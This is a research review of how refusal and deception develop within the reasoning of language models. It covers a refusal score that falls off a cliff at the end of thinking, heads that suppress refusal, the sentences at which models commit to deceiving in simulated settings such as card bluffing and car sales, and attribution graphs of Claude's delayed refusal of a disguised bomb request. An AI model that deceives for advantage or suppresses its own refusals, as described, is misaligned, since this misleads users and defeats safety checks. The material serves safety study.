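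They then applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the thinking, and rescaled the positions in each response to run from 0 to 100. In the poorly aligned models, the score rises gradually, levels off about as high as in better-aligned relatives, and falls abruptly at the closing tokens. These models include two that learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama (8 billion parameters) and one on Qwen (7 billion). The Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which do well on safety tests, show little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rise as the thinking ends.

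When the researchers cut the thinking short by inserting the closing tokens early, the drop shrank and the model refused more often. The smaller drop is partly expected, since an early cut gives the score less time to rise. The extra refusals are better evidence because they don't depend on the probe, and they suggest that something in the later thinking makes the model less likely to refuse.

### Tracing the drop to attention heads

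The closing tokens are the same in every response, so whatever makes their activations differ must arrive from earlier text through the attention heads. To find the heads responsible, the researchers take the position where the score falls and isolate one head's output there, with the other heads in its layer set to zero. They pass that output through the layer's output matrix, which gives the vector Δh that this head alone adds to the residual stream. Then they score Δh with the same probe's weights w and constant b, leaving out σ:

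head score = w · Δh + b

This is direct logit attribution with the probe's direction in place of the difference between "Sorry" and "Sure", and it also misses the effects that heads have through later components. A head that adds nothing scores b, so b is the natural dividing line between promoting and suppressing refusal. The paper instead describes scores near 1 as promoting refusal and scores near 0 as suppressing it, which can't be right because the raw score has no upper or lower limit. This mistake doesn't affect the ranking of heads.

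Most heads have little effect on refusal, but a few in the deeper layers strongly suppress it. The researchers call these refusal suppression heads. Without intervention, the two R1-distilled models respond harmfully to 31 or 32 per cent of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Setting the outputs of the top 3 per cent of heads to zero, with a rescaling step to keep the model stable, brought the rate of harmful responses below 10 per cent. In the Llama-based model, that would be about 31 of the 1,024 heads. Removing 10 per cent of heads also more than doubled the refusal score, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers had picked those heads for lowering that score.

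The fall in harmful responses is more persuasive, but a damaged model can also score as safe because the measure doesn't count gibberish as harmful. The researchers removed only 1 and 3 per cent of heads in their text-generation tests because removing many can make the output collapse. Removing an equal number of random heads, as *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* did in Llama 2, would show how much of the improvement depends on these particular heads.

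The researchers also used the drop to choose training data. They subtracted each example's final refusal score from its plateau score, then fine-tuned the model only on the examples with the largest differences. The selected share is given as 1.7 per cent in the paper's abstract and 1.3 per cent in its introduction. The 1.7 per cent figure is correct, because the results list 700 of about 40,000 examples, a 98.3 per cent reduction. The table gives the rate of harmful responses after each kind of training.

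| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama-based 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen-based 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama-based 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen-based 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| Full set | About 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Chosen by keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
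| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieves most of the improvement and lowers accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, slightly less than training on the full set does. It's harder to tell whether selecting examples by the cliff produced this result, because the comparison has no random sample of 700. Small safety sets can work well without such selection. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, report results for the same two models after training on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples built around written safety policies. Harmful responses on another benchmark fell from 37.3 to 0.3 per cent in the Llama-based model and from 49.2 to 0.2 per cent in the Qwen-based one. Both models also refused many more harmless requests.

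### Recognising harm and intending to refuse

The plateau could reflect either refusal or harmful subject matter, because every refused example in the probe's training data was a harmful request and every answered example was benign. A probe that detected only harmful subject matter would pass the validation test just as easily. Testing the probe on JailbreakBench helps only if the test includes harmful requests that the model answered.

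Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the cases that break this link. In three chat models, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At each position, they computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to. Harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the average for refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to the average for answered harmless requests at the last formatting token. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. These patterns are the basis for the separate harmfulness and refusal directions mentioned in the preceding section.

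Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues separated them by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. When they steered a harmless request along the harmfulness direction, the model's answer began to flip from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

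If reasoning models are built the same way, a cliff could appear even if the model suppresses no intention to refuse. Ordinary words in the chain of thought would encode the harmful topic and keep the score high, while the closing tokens, like the formatting tokens after an instruction, would encode the coming answer. In a model that recognises harm and complies anyway, the score would fall at the closing tokens because the probe had begun to pick up the answer instead of the topic. A well-aligned model refuses when it recognises harm, so its score would stay high. The suppression heads also fit this account, since heads that carry a signal to comply would lower the refusal score, and removing them would produce more refusals. However, Zhao and colleagues studied prompts in models without a chain of thought, so the parallel is an inference.

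One way to decide between the two accounts is to compare harmful requests that a model ends up refusing with harmful requests that it ends up answering. An intention to refuse should be stronger in the first group throughout the thinking. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, made a comparison of this kind in four open-weight reasoning models. They grouped responses by the final answer and measured the separation at 100 points along the thinking:

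J(t) = |μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)|² / S(t)

μ_R and μ_C are the average activations of responses that end in refusal and compliance, respectively, and S is the variance within the groups. The separation is large at the first thinking token, small through the middle, and large again at the end.

This shape would appear if refusing and complying responses shared a plateau and separated only when the thinking ended. That favours the simpler account, in which the plateau reflects harm. But J(t) also falls when activations vary more within each group, and wording varies most in the middle of a chain of thought. The study includes Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-8B, which are close to the models in which the cliff is weak or absent, but not the R1-distilled models in which it is clearest. Applying the original probe to refused and answered harmful requests in one of the R1-distilled models would be the decisive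 comparison.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

The cliff suggests a late change of mind. Studies that look at the behaviour itself mostly put the decision much earlier.

Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the activation at the first thinking token to predict the final outcome. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance) when they scored harmful and benign requests separately. The first word itself barely predicted the outcome, so the probe wasn't relying on that word alone. The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding about formatting tokens.

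The Princeton group also cut the thinking off at several points and generated eight answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among the eight. This measure would average 0.875 if each answer were a coin flip, and it is 0.44 when one answer differs from the other seven. After 20 per cent of the thinking the average was already below 0.2, so most cuts at that point must have produced near-unanimous answers. Agreement at one cut doesn't guarantee the same outcome after the full thinking, but the group reports that the outcome rarely changed from there on. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the sentences that seem to waver between refusing and complying made no statistically significant difference to the answer.

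Whether a model refuses still depends partly on which chain of thought it happens to write. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated up to five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain. In all four models they tested, answers to the same prompt varied far less once they fixed the chain of thought.

To find out where in the chain this happens, they kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model generate the rest ten times from each point. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains led to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome settled gradually. In the R1-distilled Llama model, it often settled after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average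 compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 continuations each. The same sentences had similar effects in the R1-distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from the same teacher model.

These are the same two models in which *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* reports a high refusal score until the thinking closes. If both results hold for the same requests, many chains of thought still have a high refusal score when compliance is already nearly certain, so the high score can't be a forecast of refusal. The attention heads at the closing tokens could still help produce the answer even if it is predictable much earlier, because the first sentence may determine what information those heads retrieve from the preceding text.

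Yang and colleagues find a drop in the R1-distilled models too, but at the start of the thinking rather than the end. They built refusal directions from the attention heads of ordinary chat models in the same families. Their score is the projection of the activation onto these directions, averaged over all layers, and a high value again means "refusing". The reasoning and chat models have fairly similar scores while processing a harmful prompt. At the first generated token, the reasoning model's score falls sharply while the chat model's stays high.

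Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the chat model is starting its refusal at that token, whereas the reasoning model is starting to think, usually with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", which it tends to write even when it later refuses. The gap also widens by very different amounts relative to the average size of the scores: 189 per cent in the 8B pair, 100 per cent in the 14B pair and only 20 per cent in the 7B pair. The intervention is more informative because it shows that the opening influences the outcome, as Yamaguchi and colleagues also found. When the researchers forced the thinking to begin with a single safety-related token, harmful responses fell from 37.4 to 4.5 per cent in the 8B model and from 49.2 to 20.1 per cent in the 7B model.

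The two signals are very unlikely to be the same quantity, since one has collapsed by the first token and the other stays high until the last. One study uses the last layer and the other an average over layers, and they derive their directions from different examples. Anyone who plots "the refusal signal" over a chain of thought has to say which direction they used, because that choice can change whether the signal appears to fail at the start of the thinking or at the end.

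A score at one token can also miss refusal information in the text the model has already written. The closing tokens can draw on all of that text, including reasons for refusing that no longer show up in the current activation. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this in the R1-distilled Llama model with 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. Interventions on the activations were less effective when the model's original reasoning stayed in place, so the written reasoning seems to help restore the refusal. The test covered only one model and didn't establish which passages have this effect, but the result fits with Yamaguchi and colleagues' experience that erasing a refusal direction works less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models and reduces their general ability more.

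### Refusal at an inserted header

The closing tokens are a natural point for a model to turn its thinking into a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* creates such points artificially by inserting the header that opens the model's turn in the middle of a response. This makes harm easier to detect, as the preceding section mentioned, and often makes the model refuse. In one test, Gemma-2-9B was given the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer and refused to continue in only 0.4 per cent of AdvBench cases. With the header inserted, it refused within the next 20 tokens in 90.8 per cent of cases. A linear probe on the header's activations flagged every case.

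An appendix examines the reason by tracking seven sparse features linked to refusal in layers 18 to 24 of a Gemma 2 chat model. The features are almost inactive while the model continues a harmful answer, then become active at the inserted header, most strongly on its last word and the line break after it. This result comes from a single prompt, and the networks that extract the features were trained on the base model instead of the chat version. It is still a useful illustration of how a refusal mechanism can be intact but inactive for long stretches of text.

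The Gemma features show the reverse of the cliff in the R1-distilled models, where the score is high in the running text and low at the formatting tokens. The models differ, and so does the kind of text, since a chain of thought discusses the request and the Gemma example is already fulfilling it. The measures may also track different things, harm for the cliff probe and refusal itself for the Gemma features, a distinction Zhao and colleagues describe.

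*Any-Depth Alignment* reports a clear gap between detecting harm and refusing in one model, the R1-distilled Qwen. The probe on the inserted header detects harmful continuations almost perfectly, but the model refuses much less reliably when it continues from the header. Twenty tokens may be too few for a reasoning model to reach a refusal, so the measured refusal rate could understate how often it would eventually refuse. Even so, a detectable sign of harm at the header clearly isn't enough to make the model refuse promptly.

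The near-perfect detection should also be discounted somewhat, because the probe may partly be detecting one model's writing style. All the harmful training examples came from a GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave, as did the text in the tests with 500 tokens of harmful text. The benign training examples came from other collections. This is less of a problem in the tests with attack prompts, because the target models wrote the responses themselves. In those tests, the probe cut the attacks' average success rate to below 3 per cent.

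Tracking features linked to refusal, like those in Gemma, through the thinking of an R1-distilled model would test the cliff more directly than another harm-trained probe. If the features are active on the plateau and fall at the closing tokens, the model loses a refusal it had prepared. If they are inactive throughout, the model detected the harm but never began to refuse.

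## Deceptive reasoning followed sentence by sentence

A stock word such as "Sorry" often signals a refusal, but deception has no equivalent. A model can weigh honesty against advantage for dozens of sentences in its chain of thought before settling on one. Several studies of when this happens measure time in sentences or reasoning steps instead of tokens.

### Sentences as units of time

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches one step of reasoning, whereas a paragraph may combine several steps. Working with sentences also takes less computation. Their 20 responses to mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so running an experiment at every sentence takes about 29 times fewer runs than at every token.

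To get one value per sentence, a researcher can average the activations of all its tokens or keep only the last token's. Averaging smooths out swings from individual words, but it also dilutes brief signals. If one token in a 20-token sentence scores 1 and the rest score 0, the sentence scores 0.05. Averaging also loses the order of events within the sentence, and the value isn't available until the sentence ends. Averaging the activations gives the same result as averaging the scores for a linear probe, but not for cosine similarity, because tokens with longer vectors have more weight in the averaged activation.

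Scalena and colleagues compared averaging with using the last token for their probe, which detects when a model has settled on an answer. They report that averaging always did worse, but in one of their results for Qwen3-14B, averaging detected the right point in 85 per cent of responses and the last token in 76 per cent. The best settings for all three of their models still used the last token.

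A sentence-level study can also identify the sentence where a change began without identifying the token that caused it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) reports that in GPT-3.5 a single token, sometimes only a space character, can redirect everything that follows.

### Finding the sentence that commits the model

The largest study of this kind is by Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*. They keep the first k sentences of a chain of thought, have the model write the rest many times, and count how often it ends up deceiving:

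p(k) = deceptive continuations ÷ all continuations from the first k sentences

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k−1)

A high p(k) means deception is likely. These counterfactual continuations show what else the model might have written from the same point. Merrill and Srivastava call the end of sentence k a deceptive commitment juncture if Δ(k) is above 0.3 and an honest one if Δ(k) is below −0.3.

Here is an invented example with ten continuations from each point, where D stands for a deceptive outcome and H for an honest one.

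| Sentences kept | Outcomes | p(k) | Δ(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H H D H H H H H D H | 0.2 | – |
| 1 | H H H D H H D H H D | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| 2 | H D H H H H H H D H | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | D D H D D D H D D D | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 4 | D D D D H D D D D D | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 5 | D D D D D D D D D D | 1.0 | +0.1 |

Sentence 3 is the commitment sentence. The standard error of each rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of the jump is √2 times as large. For p = 0.2 or 0.8, these are 0.126 and 0.18 with 10 continuations, so an approximate 95 per cent interval for the jump runs from 0.25 to 0.95, which includes values below the threshold. With 100 continuations, the standard errors fall to 0.04 and 0.057, and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.71.

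Small samples also produce false alarms. If the true rate stays at 0.5 from one sentence to the next, the rate measured with 10 continuations at each point still rises by more than 0.3 in about 6 per cent of comparisons. With 100 continuations, this happens less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

Merrill and Srivastava use 50 continuations, for which the corresponding figure is about 1 in 1,100. They checked the choice of 50 on 100 short responses from one model, using 100 continuations per sentence as the reference. Samples of 10 placed a large jump within one sentence of its reference position in 74.0 per cent of cases, and samples of 50 did so in 94.4 per cent. The average error with samples of 50 was 0.033, but the error against the true rate should be about 1.4 times as large, because they drew the smaller samples from the same 100 continuations used as the reference.

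Even so, testing every sentence would take a lot of computation, so they start with a binary search for the earliest point where p(k) exceeds 0.5, then test more points inside the interval with the largest rise. This covers 14 or 15 points in a typical chain of 43 to 70 sentences. The search would miss a brief rise and fall between two tested points. *Forking Fast* (2026) instead saves computation by pooling the samples from neighbouring positions unless the rate changes abruptly between them. It reports needing about a quarter of the usual samples to find the points of change.

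A juncture marks a large change in the probability of deception, but not necessarily a commitment to it. A rise from 0.1 to 0.45 would qualify even though most continuations would still end honestly. The measure can also understate a sentence's importance, because p(k−1) already includes the sentence's effect if the model would usually have written much the same sentence anyway. To address this, Bogdan and colleagues compare the original sentence only with replacements that have a different meaning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and keeps resampling when the removed idea reappears later in the text.

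### Deception in five simulated settings

The experiment covers four reasoning models: R1-distilled versions of Qwen (7 and 14 billion parameters) and Llama (8 billion), and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model plays a role in which it knows something the other party doesn't, and a fixed rule determines whether it deceived.

- **Bluff:** A card player is deceptive if the cards played face down don't match the rank announced.
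- **Maze Guide:** A guide is deceptive if the recommended move isn't on a shortest path to the exit.
- **Investment Advisor:** An adviser is deceptive in recommending the product with the highest commission, the lowest return and the highest volatility.
- **Car Sales:** A seller is deceptive in concealing a known defect.
- **Offer Negotiation:** A job candidate is deceptive in claiming a better offer from elsewhere.

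For each model, Merrill and Srivastava collected 12,500 pairs of responses, one honest and one deceptive from the same starting situation. Sampling all 100,000 responses took about six weeks on some 24 GPUs.

The researchers say that they never prompt for deception, which is true only in a narrow sense. The guide's instructions tell it to keep the explorer in the maze longer, false claims are part of the game in Bluff, and the job candidate chooses from a list of actions that includes claiming a higher offer. The researchers also acknowledge that their rule for Maze Guide counts an honest navigation mistake as deception. The results are better evidence about how models settle on a self-serving action than about how they form an intention to deceive.

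Many deceptive responses have no commitment sentence. The share of deceptive responses with at least one deceptive juncture is 58.2 per cent in the Qwen 7B model, 40.6 per cent in the Llama model, 26.1 per cent in the Qwen 14B model and 16.0 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the rest may drift gradually towards deception. Others may start with a probability of deception too high to rise by another 0.3. The second explanation would fit GPT-OSS-20B, where 71.0 per cent of honest responses contain a sharp turn towards honesty.

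When reasoning contains a deceptive juncture, the first one comes on average 57 to 67 per cent of the way through. The refusal decisions that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied came much earlier, and in the R1-distilled Llama model they were often settled after one sentence. The two sets of tasks have little in common, so the gap needn't reflect a general difference between refusing and deceiving.

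People can often recognise when a model commits to deception. The majority of crowd workers expected deception in 26.1 per cent of cases when the excerpt they read stopped just before the commitment sentence, and in 78.7 per cent when it included that sentence.

The wording, however, varies between settings. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings to recognise deceptive junctures in the fifth. Classifiers using word frequencies reached an AUROC of at most 0.544, barely better than chance. Those using the final-layer activation at the end of the sentence reached 0.645 to 0.714, and those using attention patterns reached 0.641 to 0.729. The most useful attention measures were how much the sentence's last token attends to its own sentence rather than earlier text, and how this changes from one sentence to the next. Combining attention with compressed activations gave 0.701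 to 0.755, so the two seem to carry partly different information. These scores are still too low for a dependable alarm. The classifiers' input also includes the commitment sentence itself, so they recognise a commitment just after it happens rather than forecasting it.

### Patching a whole sentence

To find attention heads that support the commitment, Merrill and Srivastava compare two continuations of the text before a juncture, the deceptive sentence that the model wrote and an honest alternative. They then ask how much less likely the deceptive sentence becomes if a head's activations come from the honest version.

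Testing every head by activation patching would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a gradient:

A = Σ over tokens j of [z_H(j) − z_D(j)] · ∂m/∂z_D(j)

Here z_D(j) and z_H(j) are a head's activations at the j-th token of the deceptive and honest versions, and m is the negative average log-probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. If A is large and positive, the swap should make the deceptive sentence less likely. The estimate assumes that the effect is linear in the size of the change, so the researchers use it only to rank the heads and then actually patch the top ones.

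They patch every token of the sentence because their method locates a sentence but not a particular word within it. They replace each deceptive token's activation with that of the honest token at the same position in its sentence. If the honest sentence is too short, they also use the honest text that follows it. Because this matches tokens by position and not by meaning, a verb's activation may replace a comma's.

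They chose the heads on Bluff alone, testing sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until the average probability per token fell by at least half. They then tested that set on new Bluff examples and on other settings, against four controls of the same size:

- random heads;
- random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones;
- the chosen heads with activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated responses;
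- the chosen heads with an added push in the deceptive direction, also taken from unrelated responses.

The table shows the percentage drop in average probability per token, first on Bluff and then on the other settings (three for the Qwen 7B model and four for the other models).

| Model | Heads | Honest activations | Random heads | Same-layer heads | Unrelated deceptive activations | Deceptive push |
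|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6 / 52.8 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 12.4 / 12.8 | 32.5 / 18.7 | 6.3 / 10.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2 / 48.2 | 13.6 / 11.4 | 9.1 / 10.4 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 6.4 / 6.6 |
| Llama 8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5 / 30.7 | 2.5 / 3.1 | 3.8 / 4.7 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 4.4 / 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4 / 77.3 | 27.9 / 28.8 | 25.2 / 31.4 | 67.1 / 69.1 | 21.1 / 50.6 |

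The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones, and they still matter in settings not used to choose them. The evidence that they carry anything specific to honesty is much weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences do almost as much damage as honest ones, and a push towards deception halves the deceptive sentence's average probability per token in the other settings. The honest activations also have an advantage over the unrelated ones because they come from the same conversation. Patching in a different deceptive sentence from the same starting point would be a fairer control, because only honesty would differ.

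The measure is sensitive to small changes in the average probability per token. In a 20-token sentence, halving that average makes the whole sentence about a million times less likely, and even a 10 per cent fall makes it about eight times less likely. The measure also covers only one exact wording, so the model might avoid that sentence and express the same plan in other words.

Only the steering test measured how the model behaved after an intervention. For each chosen head in the Qwen 7B model, Merrill and Srivastava subtracted the average deceptive activation from the average honest one and added the difference during the first 50 generated tokens. They used ten starting points in each setting, all with high rates of deception. The average deception rate fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent. They attribute the modest effect to the brief intervention, since the model can return to deception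 later. That is plausible, but they tested only one model and 50 starting points. The baseline of 63.0 per cent shows that the model was already leaning towards deception before the supposed commitment.

### Concept Walk

Resampling shows when the likely outcome changes but doesn't measure what the activations encode at that moment. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) track the activations directly with a method called Concept Walk. They apply it to safety decisions in Qwen3-4B, using invented requests to a music assistant, some of which ask for hateful or harmful playlists.

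They subtract the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones to get a direction v. For each reasoning step s, they average the residual stream over the step's tokens and measure how closely the result lines up with v:

h(s) = (1/|T(s)|) · Σ over t in T(s) of x(t)

α(s) = cos(h(s), v) = h(s) · v / (|h(s)| |v|)

T(s) is the set of tokens in step s, and x(t) is the activation at token t. A high α(s) means "unsafe", despite the name "safety direction".

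In the perturbation test, Li and colleagues take a finished chain of thought and insert a fluent but flawed step near the midpoint, such as an argument for making a playlist the model was about to refuse. The model then writes the rest of the reasoning and a new answer. They call the case hard if the decision changes and easy if it stays the same. These labels describe how much the answer depends on the written reasoning, not how difficult the request is.

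In hard cases, the inserted step shifts α for many steps afterwards, whereas in easy cases α moves briefly and then returns to its earlier course. Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contributes to the decision in hard cases but mostly does not in easy ones.

Much of this difference may come from how they sorted the cases. They chose v using a procedure from Arditi and colleagues that looks for the direction that best controls refusal, and they concede that v may partly encode refusal. They defined hard cases as those where the decision changed, often between refusing and complying. A signal related to refusal should stay shifted in such cases, if only because the model then writes different text.

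"Decorative" is also a strong word for the easy cases, because a model that notices a flawed step and corrects it may be relying heavily on its reasoning. Inserted text is a doubtful test in any case, because Macar and colleagues found that artificial edits to the reasoning had smaller and less stable effects on decisions than resampling did. Li and colleagues learned v with the model's thinking mode switched off, and some of their hard groups are small. They also present the main result as curves without a statistical test, so Concept Walk is a promising way to plot a signal but not yet a proven test of whether reasoning is genuine.

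### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Scalena and colleagues address the question of decorative reasoning more directly, though for mathematics, logic and science problems instead of safety decisions. As described earlier, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and make the model answer at once. Their measure is p(i), the probability of the final answer's first token after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

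i* = the i that maximises p(i) − p(i−1)

In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise is typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tends to arrive in one jump. The boundary comes after 43 to 68 per cent of the reasoning tokens in that model, depending on the test set, but after only 13 to 23 per cent in Gemma-4-26B. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. Words such as "wait" and "but" open sentences about as often after the boundary as before it, so visible hesitation is a poor sign that the answer is still undecided.

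They tested the claim by altering numbers in the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B on competition mathematics. With 20 per cent of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95 per cent when they came after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. The earlier text clearly matters more, but errors in the later text still changed more than a quarter of the answers when half the numbers were altered, which is hard to reconcile with calling that text "epiphenomenal". The comparison is also uneven, because the runs with early errors had no later text in which the model could have corrected them.

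Much of the later text is still unnecessary. On one mathematics test, GPT-OSS-20B kept 98 per cent of its full accuracy and used 26 per cent fewer reasoning tokens when it was stopped after a probe had classified five sentences in a row as settled.

Forcing an answer shows what the model would output if interrupted, while resampling shows where it would end up if left to continue. Bogdan and colleagues found that the two methods identify different sentences as most influential. Calculations have the largest effect on forced answers, whereas plans and changes of approach have the largest effect when the model continues freely. A plan can make an answer nearly inevitable long before the model could produce it if interrupted. The boundary that Scalena and colleagues measure may therefore come after the outcome was fixed, and a forced answer could likewise miss an early plan to deceive.

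## Attribution graphs built at successive steps of a response

Resampling can locate the sentence at which an outcome changes, but it doesn't explain how the model came to write that sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such explanations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic. One case is a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. The model refused an undisguised version from the first word, but here it wrote the dangerous word, began to answer, and then refused in its next sentence, which opened with "However".

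To find out why the refusal came late, the researchers built attribution graphs at several points in the response and compared them. They needed more than one because each graph estimates how the model's internal features led to a single output token.

### How a graph is built

MLP layers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a separate network that takes an MLP layer's input and learns to reproduce its output from sparse features. In one common version,

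f = TopK(ReLU(W₁ · x + b₁))

MLP(x) ≈ W₂ · f + b₂

where x is the MLP's input, f holds the strength of every feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, gave each layer of Llama-3.1-8B 131,072 features and let at most 128 of them be active at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers as well.

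A transcoder never reproduces the MLP exactly, so the graph includes error nodes that hold the difference. The researchers also record the model's attention patterns (the weights that heads give to earlier positions) and keep them fixed. With these quantities and the normalisation scales held constant, the remaining paths between features are linear, and the influence of a source s on a target t is a simple product:

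influence of s on t = activation of s × weight of the path from s to t

If a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 5 and its path to a feature that promotes "Austin" has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The numbers are invented, but the features come from a real example in which Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

Tracing starts at the logit of an output token and works backwards, first to the features that raised it, then to the features that activated those, and so on to the input tokens. Some software starts from several candidate tokens at the same position. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues used up to ten, enough to cover 95 per cent of the probability. The software then prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that account for most of the influence, for instance 80 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues then grouped related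 features by hand into "supernodes".

The attribution graph describes the transcoder version of the model, so researchers tested the graph's main paths by changing features in the original model. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

### A refusal delayed until the next sentence

For the undisguised request, Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for "I", the word with which Claude usually starts a refusal. Features for "bomb" and "make" together activate features for making a bomb. These then activate features for harmful requests, which promote the refusal.

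In the first graph for the disguised request, by contrast, Claude assembles the dangerous word from fragments that each influence the output separately, without combining them into a representation of the whole word. It misspells the word about 10 per cent of the time, as expected if it works piece by piece. At this point it has not had a chance to recognise what the request is about.

Once Claude had written the word, it could recognise the topic, yet the graphs for the next few tokens show mostly copying and grammar. They don't explain why no refusal started, because a graph contains only active features. The researchers checked inactive and weakly active features separately and found two harm-related ones at about 30 and 10 per cent of their strength when the request was undisguised. They suspected that Claude had not yet connected the topic with the request for instructions. When they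 artificially activated a "make a bomb" feature on the dangerous word at ten times its later strength, harmful-request features became active and Claude could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6 per cent at most.

Claude connects the disguised request to making a bomb when it restates the request at the start of its answer. The bomb-making features then reach about 80 per cent of their strength in the undisguised case, but Claude has only about a 5 per cent chance of beginning a refusal there. A word later, about 30 per cent of continuations still avoid giving details. After Claude names the first ingredient, it is very likely to go on listing ingredients until the clause or sentence ends. In the graph for "However", harmful-request features then act together with features that mark a new sentence.

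The harm can therefore be detected in the model's internal representations for several tokens while the model continues to comply. A harm probe's score would probably rise before a refusal probe's, although nobody ran either on this response.

The role of the new sentence was harder to trace. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and kept the attention patterns frozen, Claude mostly dropped the "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, Claude continued to comply. The graph identified the right features, but they seem to help start the refusal mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph can't represent.

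### Influence through words already written

In a graph for a later token, all the preceding tokens are inputs, including those the model wrote. The path to "However" can therefore be traced back only as far as the phrase about making a bomb in Claude's answer. Explaining why Claude wrote that phrase requires an earlier graph, whose output token is an input token of the later one.

The prompt can influence a late token in two ways. Attention heads can read the prompt directly, or the prompt can affect earlier words in the response that the heads then read. A single graph covers the first route and only the last part of the second. Joining graphs numerically is difficult because the software chooses one token at each step. A small change in the logits may have no effect on that choice, or it may change the token and everything after it. Lindsey and colleagues examine their graphs side by side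 and don't calculate a combined effect. Resampling measures the combined effect but doesn't show the path that produced it.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case where the words already written sustain a refusal. Claude refused another disguised version of the bomb request, but the graph for its first word contained no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. This suggested that the verb in the request hardly mattered. When the researchers changed the question to how to *detect* a bomb, Claude still refused, saying that it does not advise on "creating" weapons.

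They then built a graph for the word "creating", which traced the word to both the topic of bombs and the refusal already under way. After an opening such as "I do not provide", the sentence has to continue with something that Claude would refuse. Suppressing the refusal features changed the continuation to "bomb detection", which matched the question. The researchers present this as an informal early result, and it concerns a handful of prompts, but it shows how a model's description of a request can come from the sentence it has started instead of from the request itself.

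### Matching features across graphs

The easiest way to compare graphs is to follow the same feature across them, because a transcoder's features are the same at every token. But a transcoder may divide one concept among several features, so a drop in one feature's activation could mean only that another now represents the concept. A feature can also play different roles in different contexts. In the Dallas example, one "Texas" feature responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection with the state matters there.

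Grouping features reduces the first problem but relies on the researcher's labels. One feature in Anthropic's update seemed to be about making bombs, judging by the text that activated it. In further tests, it responded more strongly to a username containing "bomb" than to a request for instructions. If that feature's activation rose during a response, a graph with the original label would overstate the danger.

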